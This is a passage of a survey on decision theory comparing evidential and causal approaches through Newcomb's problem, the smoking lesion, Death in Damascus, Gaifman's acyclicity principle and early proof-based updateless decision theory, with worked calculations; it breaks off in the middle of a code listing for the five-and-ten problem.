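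The argument requires that the agent fully know its motives and that the common cause work only through them. Suppose instead that the lesion also weakens people's resistance to the urge, so that 95% of those with both the lesion and the urge smoke, compared with 50% of those with the urge alone. An agent that has noticed its urge starts with a probability of 0.9 for the lesion, as before. But smoking raises that probability to about 0.94, and abstaining lowers it to about 0.47. The agent expects about −84 if it smokes and −47 if it abstains, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

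Eells set such cases aside. According to Khan, he assumed that the agent believes the common cause has too little influence on its decision rule to matter. This is plausible for a lesion, but much less so for Newcomb's predictor. People who take one box and people who take both usually want the same money and believe the same facts about the boxes. They differ in how they reason from those beliefs and desires to a choice, and a good predictor would presumably look for this difference. So an agent that knew all its beliefs and desires could still learn something about the prediction from its choice.

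If the agent also knows its decision rule and has worked out what the rule recommends, its choice gives it no new evidence. But the agent is then certain what it will do, so probabilities conditional on the alternative are undefined. The tickle defence therefore requires an agent that knows itself well enough for its act to be uninformative but is still slightly unsure what it will do.

### Ratifiability

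Jeffrey's version, published in the same years, does not mention common causes. He held that an agent should act on the beliefs and desires it will have at the end of deliberation, when it has decided but not yet acted. Let dA be the final decision to do A. The agent supposes dA and compares all its options on that supposition. A is ratifiable if it does at least as well as every alternative:

E[U | A and dA] ≥ E[U | B and dA], for every option B.

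In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has made a final decision to take one box and the predictor foresees decisions with 99% reliability. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 whatever the agent goes on to do. Carrying out the decision is worth $990,000, but switching to both boxes at the last moment is worth $991,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided to take both, taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the decision to take both is ratifiable.

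Jeffrey applied the same reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. Once a prisoner has decided, he learns almost nothing more about the other prisoner's choice by acting. Only defection is ratifiable, even if the two prisoners think alike.

This revises EDT, whereas Eells had tried to defend the rule as it stood. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* similarly distinguishes defending evidential theories unrevised from revising them conservatively. What the revised rule recommends also depends on what the predictor foresees. In the calculation above, an agent that decides to take both boxes but takes one by mistake will probably find the opaque box empty, because the predictor foresaw the decision. If the predictor also foresees mistakes, taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full, even after a decision to take both. EDT's original comparison, which favors one box, then holds whichever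 decision the agent supposes it has made, so only taking one box is ratifiable.

Some problems have no ratifiable option. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* credits the best-known example, Death in Damascus, to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who introduced it in 1978. In Khan's version, a woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city for the appointment by predicting where she would be, and she dies if she is there. Survival is worth 10 to her, and the journey subtracts 1.

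| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 0 | 10 |
| She flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death's predictions are 99% reliable, a woman who has decided to stay expects 0.1 from staying and 8.9 from fleeing. Once she has decided to flee, she expects −0.9 from fleeing and 9.9 from staying. Whichever she decides, she would rather do the opposite. Plain EDT gives a stable recommendation to stay, because she will almost certainly die either way and staying spares her the journey.

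### Deliberation as a process

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled how the agent changes its mind as it deliberates. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option and calculates the options' expected utilities. It then raises the probability of options with higher expected utility than its current mixture and lowers the others. These new probabilities are evidence about the state of the world, so the agent recalculates and adjusts again. Deliberation ends when recalculating would no longer change the probabilities.

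This evidence often makes no difference to a causal agent. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two boxes with identical contents. Each holds $100 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take the left box, and $10 if it expected the right. As the agent leans towards the left box, it should become more confident that both boxes hold $100, so a causal agent remains indifferent between them. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box rather than the right, which would seem a waste to a friend who can see inside. Gallow argues that people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over what is the case.

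In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the agent's leanings affect which option a causal agent prefers. Let f be the woman's probability of fleeing. Her probability that Death is in Aleppo is then

s = 0.99 × f + 0.01 × (1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

Staying is worth 10s to her, and fleeing is worth 9(1 − s) − s = 9 − 10s. Suppose she starts at f = 0.2 and at each step adds 0.025 to f for every unit by which fleeing looks better than staying.

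| P(flee) | P(Death in Aleppo) | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | New P(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 | 0.322 |
| 0.322 | 0.326 | 3.26 | 5.74 | 0.384 |
| 0.384 | 0.387 | 3.87 | 5.13 | 0.416 |
| 0.416 | 0.418 | 4.18 | 4.82 | 0.432 |

Each step covers about half of the remaining distance. The process converges on s = 0.45, where both options are worth 4.5 and f is about 0.449. If she starts out nearly certain to flee, staying looks better and f falls towards the same point. (Khan gives the equilibrium as 0.474, but at that value staying is worth about 4.75 and fleeing about 4.25, so the woman would still be moving towards staying.)

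It is not obvious what she should do once her probability of going to Aleppo settles at 0.449. In Skyrms's model she can only stay or flee, so that probability means she is still undecided. According to Khan, causal deliberation recommends the mixture itself in the versions developed by Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and James Joyce in 2012. She could carry it out with a chance device that sends her to Aleppo 44.9% of the time. The mixture is ratifiable because, once she has settled on it, she has no reason to prefer either city.

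Joyce follows deliberation this far because he thinks a rational choice should use all the available information, including what the agent learns from its own leanings. At f = 0.2 the woman has strong reason to flee, but she would be acting on an estimate that she would change as soon as she thought further. Once she reaches the equilibrium, staying and fleeing have equal expected utility, and on Joyce's view either is permissible. Brad Armendt later allowed a rational agent to stop sooner if thinking uses up time or other resources.

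A defender of EDT can object that 4.5 is far too high. If Death is 99% reliable about where people end up, including people who use chance devices, then women who follow this advice survive 1% of the time and pay for the journey 44.9% of the time. They average 0.1 − 0.449, or about −0.35, while women who simply stay average 0.1. A causal theorist will answer that the women's choices did not determine where Death went. If Death cannot foresee the chance device's result, the objection fails and the mixture is worth 4.5.

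### Can deliberation make EDT agree with CDT?

Eells and Jeffrey had said little about how an agent gains the self-knowledge their arguments relied on. Skyrms tried to describe that process and found that it did not produce the result they expected.

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent prefers one box as long as

P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes) > 0.001,

because the million is a thousand times the visible $1,000. If deliberation leaves this gap alone, the agent ends up taking one box. Skyrms therefore assumed, in the spirit of the tickle defence, that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. An agent that leans towards one box becomes more confident of taking it, and the gap narrows. But when the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better and the agent is pushed back. It comes to rest where the gap is exactly 0.001, almost sure of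 taking one box but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts".

Suppose the gap is 3.92 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking both boxes, so that it is 0.98 when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5). The resting point is then at p ≈ 0.00026, and the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes only if it starts out more than 99.97% sure that it will.

Eells replied in 1984 that agents also feel some urgency to act, which keeps them from staying undecided. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, so an agent that needs it to reach the causal answer is following a different theory. He proposes instead that the gap between the two conditional probabilities closes as deliberation proceeds, however certain the agent is about its act, while p follows Skyrms's rule. The agent may lean towards one box at first. Once the gap is below 0.001, it turns towards both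 boxes and continues until it is certain, because the gap never reopens.

This secures agreement in Newcomb's problem, but largely by assumption. Huttegger assumes that thinking about one's inclinations eventually removes every correlation between act and prediction, except for agents who expect not to be fully effective. For example, an agent might believe that the predictor knows more about its decision-making than the agent itself can learn by reflection. Many people would describe Newcomb's predictor this way.

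It is also unclear what the agent has learned. In Huttegger's simplest model the two conditional probabilities add up to 1, so they become equal at one half. The agent began by trusting the predictor, but it ends up certain that it will take both boxes and gives the million an even chance. Huttegger calls this an artefact of the simple model and lets the probabilities vary separately in a fuller one. But requiring them to become equal does not determine their shared value, whereas in the smoking example the agent's knowledge of its urge fixed the probability of the lesion at 0.9.

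In Newcomb's problem the meeting point does not affect the choice, but Khan shows that it matters in Death in Damascus. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the woman stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. An evidential agent values staying at 10x and fleeing at 9 − 10y, so

value of fleeing − value of staying = 9 − 10(x + y).

The preference depends on the sum of the two probabilities, and making them equal does not fix that sum. If Death is 99% reliable, x starts at 0.01 and y at 0.99. Khan thinks the most plausible assumption is that each moves the same distance, so that they meet at 0.5 and their sum stays at 1. Staying is then always worth 1 more than fleeing, so the evidential agent becomes certain to stay, while the deliberating causal agent settles on a mixture. The evidential agent would reach that mixture only if her two probabilities followed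 a different path and met at 0.45 just as her probability of fleeing reached the right value. With this kind of self-knowledge, an agent who follows EDT treats states as independent of her acts, but she does not thereby acquire the causal theorist's probabilities for those states.

### Spohn's decision about the decision

Spohn defended taking both boxes from 1976 until he changed his mind some thirty years later. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he keeps CDT but changes the causal model. An ordinary model contains the agent's possible acts and the events they might influence. A reflexive model also contains the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. The decision situation is the act's only direct cause, but it can have other effects. For example, people reveal their intentions through expressions and gestures before they act.

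Spohn develops the idea with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he need not drink the toxin to be paid. By noon the scan will be over, so he will have no reason to drink, and if he foresees this, it is hard to see how he can form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. If the man truly decides then and does not reopen the question, his decision causes both the payment and the drinking. This is the best decision he can make, because the money outweighs the illness.

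In Eells's model of Newcomb's problem, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision causes the act. In Spohn's model, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. The predictor may have observed how consistently rational the agent is. On this model, deciding to take one box makes the million more likely by ordinary forward causation.

Two versions of the smoking problem make the difference clearer. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining does not prevent cancer, and Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. If instead the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second version.

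An agent that is deciding does not usually include its own decision in its model, so Spohn gives a procedure for removing it. The act and the prediction are both effects of the decision, so they remain correlated after it is deleted. Spohn represents this correlation by an arrow from the act to the prediction, whatever their order in time. He then cuts any arrows leading into the act, in keeping with his earlier ban on act probabilities. In the resulting model, taking one box has the higher expected utility, as it does for EDT. The backward arrow, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow", represents the deleted decision, not any influence of the present on the past.

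A causal theorist can use Spohn's own assumptions to resist this. His reflexive model requires the agent to be certain which decision situation it is in. Given that certainty, the act carries no further information about the prediction, as Eells argued, and taking the second box would gain the agent another $1,000. Spohn avoids this result because he evaluates the decision, regards the act as merely carrying it out, and holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

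That is reasonable for the toxin, where the man knows about the offer before the deadline. But in Newcomb's problem the agent may hear of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. Even causal theorists who think it rational to train oneself beforehand to take one box would need to be persuaded that a rational person already has that commitment without deliberate training.

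Spohn had already applied a similar idea to games in a 2003 paper, using what he called dependency equilibria. He assigns probabilities to combinations of the players' acts, so that each player's act can be evidence about the other's. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability maximizes its player's expected utility conditional on that act. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can be certain to cooperate in a dependency equilibrium. Defection then has probability zero, so its conditional expected utility is undefined. Spohn defines it as a limit, using distributions that give every act a positive probability and letting the probability of defection approach zero. If the players' rare defections nearly always coincide, defecting has a lower expected utility than cooperating. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

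### Robots that do not know what they want

The tickle defence raises a difficulty for the smoking lesion problem. If everyone follows EDT and abstains, people with the lesion do not smoke more than others, so the correlation that made them abstain does not exist. If they notice their urges, following EDT leads them to smoke. Demski therefore looked for a consistent version of the problem in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) (a steelman is the strongest form of an argument).

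Demski imagines two types of robot, built in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers get 10 utility from smoking, while the others lose 1 because smoking costs money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and will destroy all of them, whether they smoke or not, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this but do not know which type they are. The part of each robot that holds its beliefs cannot access its utility function, but the part that calculates the value of its options can. A robot therefore chooses according to its own tastes but can learn about them only from what it does.

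Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each also smokes with some tiny probability ε as exploration, the practice of occasionally trying every action. Then the smoke-lovers can neither all smoke nor all abstain. If they all smoked and the other robots almost never did, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of being on the list, so it would be worth about −90, while abstaining would be worth about 0. If both types smoked only with probability ε, smoking would not be evidence of being on the list, and smoke-lovers would smoke to get the extra 10.

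They settle between the two. A reader of the post worked out that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 1.5ε. A robot that smokes then has a 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6 chance of being a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. A robot that abstains has almost exactly a 0.5 chance of being one, which also gives −50. Smoke-lovers are therefore indifferent, and nearly all of them abstain and are destroyed anyway. A smoke-lover that follows CDT estimates its chance of destruction at 0.5 whether or not it smokes. It smokes because it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50.

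Demski thinks EDT makes a real mistake here, and that choosing a policy in advance would not correct it, because the robots were never ignorant in a way that would have helped them choose better. He grants that the mistake may depend on a bad design that prevents the robots from noticing their own tastes.

Another reader replied that the same ignorance can lead CDT to the wrong choice. In this reader's version, a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and −90 if not, other robots always get −100 from smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A causal smoke-lover gives itself a 0.5 chance of being destroyed, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it. It therefore values smoking at about 10 and smokes, which is the right choice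 because the hunter does destroy smoke-lovers.

The reader attributed the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. The robots consider the possibility that they are not smoke-lovers, but they value the outcomes in that case with a smoke-lover's utilities. If a robot used a non-smoke-lover's utilities for that case, its choice would no longer give it indirect evidence about its own tastes.

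Demski tentatively suggested a rule that combines conditioning and intervening. To evaluate an act, the robot conditions on doing it, then calculates how much worse it would have done if something had set its act to the alternative. In the original problem, if smoke-lovers smoke and the others do not, smoking gains −90 − (−100) = 10 and abstaining gains 0 − 10 = −10, so smoke-lovers do smoke. With the revised payoffs, abstaining gains 0 − (−90) = 90 and smoking gains 10, so the smoke-lover abstains again, although Demski thought the rule would work there too.

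A third commenter defended CDT's caution with a story about a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. A good person who doesn't know she is good, and thinks most people are evil, should leave the sword alone. But if she feels a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, and knows that an evil person would not feel it, she can safely pick it up.

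## Self-reference in choice: Gilboa, Gaifman and the acyclicity principle in the 1990s

An agent can also learn about its choice from a prediction, and may then do something else. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious man called Bob. If Bob hears that he has at least a 50% chance of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower figure, he does. The machine is accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but no figure it could show him would be right.

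This is a diagonal argument, similar to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Three things cannot all coexist: a procedure that predicts everything accurately, a procedure that always does the opposite of the prediction it receives, and a working system that feeds the first procedure's output into the second. Bob could also carry out both procedures himself, by predicting his own choice and then doing the opposite. An agent disposed to do this cannot choose on the basis of an accurate prediction of its own choice.

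Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, show that the argument works even in a deterministic world. A predictor must write down a prediction P, which is 0 or 1, before an agent takes an action A, also 0 or 1. The prediction succeeds if P = A. But an agent that reads P and does the opposite makes A = not-P, so the predictor would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution however much information and computing power it has. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, the agent will do 1. The predictor can work this out in advance, but if it wrote 1 instead, the agent would do 0.

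An observer outside the universe has no such difficulty, because the agent cannot react to the observer's prediction. The observer can foresee both that the predictor will write 0 and that the agent will do 1. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability from outside the universe, but not from within it. An agent can defy a prediction even if the predictor keeps it secret, provided the agent can calculate it.

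The diagonal argument doesn't require free will, since a very short program can output 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1. It also doesn't rule out accurate self-prediction in general. An agent that always does what it reads makes either prediction come true, and a man who learns that he will help his neighbor fix a shed may see no reason to do otherwise. Even for Bob, a prediction of "exactly 50%" would be accurate if he responded to it by tossing a fair coin. The argument shows that no method of self-prediction works for every possible agent, which is a much weaker claim than Levi's and Spohn's thesis.

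### Models that assume the choice is known

Economists faced a different problem, because their models of games often assumed self-prediction. These models typically list possible states of the world, each specifying what every player does and believes, and assume that players know their own choices. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, argued that formal definitions of decision, choice and rationality should avoid this assumption. He started from the argument that identical, rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought this argument, sound or not, pointed to a possible inconsistency in the usual formal treatment of knowledge and decision.

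Bonanno illustrates the problem in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* with a player who has chosen A and believes that the other player has chosen C, which gives her a payoff of 2. Whether her choice is rational depends on what she would have got from B. But she plays A in every state she considers possible, so her beliefs in the model don't cover what would happen if she played B. Game theorists usually work this out by holding her belief about the other player fixed. On that assumption, she would have got 0 from B, so A was rational.

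This seemingly harmless technical convention makes defection the only rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma. If a player instead believes that the other will match whatever she does, cooperating is best given her beliefs. The convention therefore settles the dispute between EDT and CDT. Bonanno prefers to model the beliefs a player has before choosing, which cover the consequences of each option but not which option she will take. He also quotes the 1999 version of Gilboa's paper. There Gilboa, like Levi, exempts later choices, because he treats a later decision as made by a different "agent" of the same person.

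### The Irrational Man

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, tried to explain why an agent's reasons should leave out its own choosing. In his simplest example, two boxes each contain $10, and Adam can take the left box or both. Mr. Z., a perfect reasoner whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally.

Without the promise of a bonus, Adam should take both boxes. So he might take only one, as the irrational choice, and expect $110. But taking one box to get $110 is rational, so he gets no bonus and leaves with $10. If he foresees this and takes both boxes as what now seems the irrational choice, expecting $120, that is rational too, and he leaves with $20. Whichever choice he makes in the hope of the bonus, he will wish he had made the other.

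Gaifman compares this with the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. One response is that the Liar is neither true nor false. Adam could similarly decide that neither choice counts as rational or irrational, ignore the promise and take both boxes for $20. But then taking both is the only rational choice, so taking one would be irrational and would earn the bonus after all. The same problem arises with the strengthened Liar, "This sentence is not true". If it is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which makes it true.

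Tossing a coin doesn't help either. If tossing one were rational, Adam would get no bonus for it and would do better by taking both boxes. Gaifman concludes that a rational agent cannot aim for the bonus, so Adam should ignore the promise and take both boxes. Unlike the Liar, the promise still has a meaning for everyone else. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing it the worse choice, Mr. Z. would owe him $100.

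The opposite promise, a bonus for acting rationally, creates no contradiction, but Adam cannot use it as a reason either. He takes both boxes and collects $120. Suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. If Adam pays him to secure the bonus, he spends $11 to get $10, which is irrational, so he loses the bonus. This supports Gaifman's diagnosis better than the Irrational Man does, because here the promise comes true and Adam still cannot use it as a reason.

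### Cassandra's paradox

In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee the future, but nobody believed her. In Gaifman's modern version, a man called Clive asks his friend Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who is known for correctly predicting people's behavior, warns Eve that Clive is unlikely to keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve learns of this prediction.

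Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, and the better Cassandra's record is, the more weight Eve gives her. Refusing the loan has a utility of 0.

| | Repaid with interest | Repaid without interest | Money lost | Expected utility of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 13 | 7 | −16 | |
| Eve's probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Cassandra's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
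| Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
| Combined, Cassandra's weight 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Cassandra's weight starts at 0.8, so Eve should refuse. But if Eve refuses, Cassandra's forecast about her is wrong, and Cassandra's weight falls to 0.7, which makes lending look better. If Eve lends, the forecast is right, Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, and Eve should have refused.

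The problem doesn't depend on this way of combining probabilities. Suppose Eve counts as an expert anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions. She follows experts' advice and otherwise does what she feels like, which is to lend the money. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses to lend, Cassandra's record becomes seven out of nine, or 78%, and she no longer counts as an expert. If Eve lends, the record becomes eight out of nine, and Eve should have taken the expert's advice.

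Gaifman answers that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence of how good the advice is. While she deliberates, she should disregard the forecast about herself, leave the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan. The forecast will then turn out wrong and count against Cassandra next time.

He adds an opposite case in which Jonah, named after the prophet, gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Suppose Jonah has been right seven times out of nine, just short of Eve's 80% rule. If Eve takes his advice, he will have been right eight times out of ten and will count as an expert. This involves no contradiction, but the advice becomes worth following only because Eve follows it, which seems no better a reason than the one Cassandra's forecast gave her.

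Yet an evidential reasoner can handle Cassandra without discarding anything. Conditional on lending, Cassandra's weight is above 0.8 and the loan is worth less than −0.86. Conditional on refusing, Eve gets 0. EDT therefore recommends refusing, as Gaifman does. The loop appears only when Eve supposes that she refuses and then asks whether lending would have been better. In Jeffrey's terms, neither option is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus. Eve will regret whatever she does, but that alone does not show that her evidence about Cassandra was illegitimate.

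### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman looks for that argument in what it means to choose for a reason. He represents a choice as "I make A true, for reasons R". The acyclicity principle states that R may refer to A and to the other available options, but not, in any essential way, to the agent's choosing among them. The reasons are supposed to produce the choice, so they cannot depend on the choice already having been made. He takes the principle to be a requirement of coherence that would hold even if nobody had thought of the paradoxes.

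The principle depends on the difference between A and choosing A. If Mr. Z. offers Adam $100 for making A true, Adam has an ordinary reason to make it true. Suppose Mr. Z. instead offers the money for *choosing* to make A true, and checks with a device clamped to Adam's head. Adam can try to look sincere, but he cannot form an intention merely in order to have it. Kavka's toxin puzzle involves the same difficulty.

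The one exception is what Gaifman calls signaling, where the act of choosing is part of the reason for the choice, but only as something another person will believe. A woman may go to the airport to meet a friend who doesn't need her help, so that the friend will know she chose to come. Signaling may also be deceptive. If Mr. Z. were fallible and didn't know that Adam had heard about the bonus, Adam could reasonably take one box to make Mr. Z. think him irrational. Adam could not signal to himself in this way unless one part of him were acting like a separate person.

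An estimate of how likely the agent is to choose A refers to its choosing A, so the acyclicity principle implies Levi's and Spohn's bans on using such estimates in deliberation. Gaifman allows several apparent exceptions by defining choice narrowly. Suppose someone has decided to take whichever option scores higher in a long calculation, and a friend who calculates faster announces the answer. She may rely on the friend because she has already chosen the rule. On his account, someone who thinks she will probably accept a job has left the decision to a "partner" who acts on feeling and whose habits she knows well.

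The faster friend is a good example because such a friend would let an agent with a fixed decision rule estimate the rule's output before finishing the calculation. The job example is less convincing. Most people who expect to accept a job have not handed the decision to anyone, and if every successful self-prediction counts as delegation, no example could contradict the principle. Bob's case is also hard to reconcile with the principle. Askell argues that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, he commits no fallacy by considering what he expects to do. Gaifman allows people to choose in bizarre ways in order to be original, but Bob's way of choosing requires a prediction of the choice, which the principle excludes.

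### Choices and the given world

For an agent that uses probabilities, Gaifman turns the principle into a constraint on its beliefs. He calls an event "given-world" if, in the agent's judgment, its choice has no bearing on it. Events in the past usually qualify. If X is the event that the agent takes some option and Y is a given-world event, the agent's probabilities should satisfy

P(Y | X) = P(Y).

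This is milder than Spohn's ban, because the agent may assign a probability to X, provided that X is not evidence about Y. Gaifman thinks that act probabilities are usually harmless, and that the problem comes from a correlation hidden in the agent's prior probabilities.

The two are connected, however. Every case in which Y happens is a case in which the agent either does X or doesn't, so P(Y) is at most P(X) + P(Y | not X). Gaifman derives the bounds

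P(Y) − P(Y | not X) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − [P(Y) − P(Y | X)].

Suppose a student thinks it 50% likely that he is talented, but only 20% likely if he doesn't study. This commits him to a probability of at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 that he will study, even if he has never considered the question. If he also thinks it 80% likely that he is talented if he studies, the same inequality applied to his *not* being talented shows that the probability that he will study is at most 1 − (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.7. His beliefs about his talent restrict the probability of studying in this way unless he treats talent and studying as independent.

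In the malfunction example, the constraint leads to the same good choice as Spohn's causal model. Choosing the better option does not affect whether the agent is already broken, so the agent is not allowed to treat its choice as a sign of malfunction.

It is more awkward for Eve, because her prior must treat the forecast, together with Cassandra's excellent record, as no evidence about whether Eve will lend the money. She can still learn from Cassandra's predictions about everyone else. Gaifman admits that this is "far from trivial". Eve has to ignore evidence that any of her friends would find persuasive, so she needs to be confident that the principle is right.

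### Identical twins

Gaifman next considers two arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. The first, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made in 1983, is that rationality must recommend the same choice to two players in the same position. They can therefore only both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a similar argument and extends it to a player's atom-by-atom replica. The second argument relies on the players' similarity instead of their rationality. If they are twins who reason alike, each will probably do what the other does.

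Gaifman rejects both because the player's own choosing is among the reasons for the choice. He adds that they are self-refuting. If the argument for cooperating is good, the other player will accept it and cooperate, and then it is better to defect. But someone who believes the choices are correlated need not accept this last step, because if she changes her mind and defects, her twin has probably done so too. Gaifman holds the twin's choice fixed while she changes hers, as CDT does.

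He does allow a version without the cycle. If facts other than the players' reasons show that their *acts* are likely to match, a player may use the match to calculate expected utilities. Let r be the average of two probabilities, that the twin cooperates if she does and that he defects if she does. Cooperating then has the higher expected utility when

2r > 1 + d/e,

where e is each player's payoff if both cooperate and d is each player's payoff if both defect. With payoffs of 10 and 1, r must exceed 0.55. With payoffs of 1,000 and 1 the threshold is 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought that a mild similarity between the players could easily make r that large.

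Gaifman replies that Lewis has confused similarity with correlation. Two identical fair coins, tossed in separate rooms, will land heads about equally often in the long run, but how one lands is no evidence of how the other lands. Here r is exactly 0.5, and reaching the threshold of 0.5005 would require a correlation of 0.001. Showing that the coins had such a correlation would take very strong evidence, since chance alone would commonly produce an apparent correlation of that size in a million pairs of tosses.

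The argument works for coins known to be fair. Now suppose the coins share an unknown bias, and each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If one lands heads, the other has a 0.82 probability of landing heads, although neither influences the other. The correlation disappears once someone learns the bias, much as the tickle defence would predict. A player who doesn't yet know how people like her choose seems closer to this case than to Gaifman's. The analogy fails altogether for exact copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs, because they have no independent tosses to make them differ.

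### What a choice bears on

Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem, although he refuses to infer correlation from likeness. He first removes the predictor, because using a prediction of Eve's choice as a reason for that choice would create a cycle. In his version, Eve has seen a long series of trials, some with other players and some of her own. The opaque box nearly always held the large sum when the player took only that box, and was nearly always empty when the player took both. Eve knows of no way for her choice to affect what is already in the box.

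If Eve judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents, the independence constraint applies, so she must treat the whole record as irrelevant and take both boxes. If she judges that it does, the contents are not a given-world event, so the constraint does not apply and she should take one box. Gaifman thinks she cannot reasonably hold the first judgment against so much evidence. He compares someone who does to a gambler who sees a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and still bets on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. Lewis had said that it was not his fault if Newcomb's problem rewarded irrational people. Gaifman answers that an unlucky player can do something about it by taking one box.

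He imagines a world where people play for $10,000 in the opaque box and $10 in the other, so that they can play many thousands of rounds without causing inflation. He predicts that he would soon switch to one box, and suspects that Lewis would too. A causal theorist can accept the prediction about behavior but deny that it settles what is rational.

The acyclicity principle may beg the question against the evidential reasoner, depending on what "no bearing" means. If it means "no causal influence", an agent must treat its choice as independent of everything the choice does not cause. EDT then agrees with CDT by stipulation, and an evidential reasoner has no reason to accept the principle. If it means "no evidential relevance", the principle requires a choice to be independent of whatever it is not evidence about, which nobody disputes. Gaifman uses causation as the normal test but lets a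 strong enough record override it. His principle then requires Eve to be consistent, so she cannot treat the contents of the box as fixed background at one point and as something her choice reveals at another.

Bonanno cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that a player may expect two opponents to act alike because they went to the same business school, even though neither influences the other. Nobody calls that expectation irrational, but one might still defend the causal reading by arguing that an agent's own choice is special. Gaifman would say that the onlooker treats the two opponents' choices as events, whereas agents must give reasons for their own choices and cannot cite causes instead. But an evidential reasoner who went to the same school gives as her reason for cooperating what will probably happen if she does, not her education, and Gaifman accepts reasons of that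 form in Newcomb's problem.

He gives no general rule for deciding when a record of correlation shows that a choice bears on something it doesn't cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a long record also connects smoking with the lesion, yet few people would conclude that abstaining bears on whether they have it. Eve's record includes her own earlier choices, made for reasons, while the smoker's describes other people who may have just followed an urge. That difference could matter, but it doesn't come from the acyclicity principle, because an agent must decide what its choice bears on before applying the principle.

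## Agents that prove theorems about their own code, 2010 to 2014

Around 2010, contributors to the internet forum LessWrong began describing agents that know their own source code and that of their world, and that search for proofs of what each action leads to. They wanted a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed there in 2009. As Benson-Tilsen explains in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014), an agent following Dai's theory works out the expected utility of each possible policy by supposing that its algorithm follows that policy. It then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Like EDT, the theory conditions on the agent's own choice, but it treats the choice as the output of an algorithm that may also be running elsewhere, for example inside a predictor.

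The proof-based version replaces conditional expectations with logical implications. Let A() be the agent's output and U() the output of the world program, which is the agent's utility. For each action a, the agent looks for a number u such that it can prove

A() = a → U() = u.

The agent then takes the action with the highest proven utility. The arrow has its usual meaning in logic, so an implication is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Any implication with a false left side is therefore true, including "If 7 is even, then 7 is divisible by 100" and any claim about what follows from an action the agent does not take.

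### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
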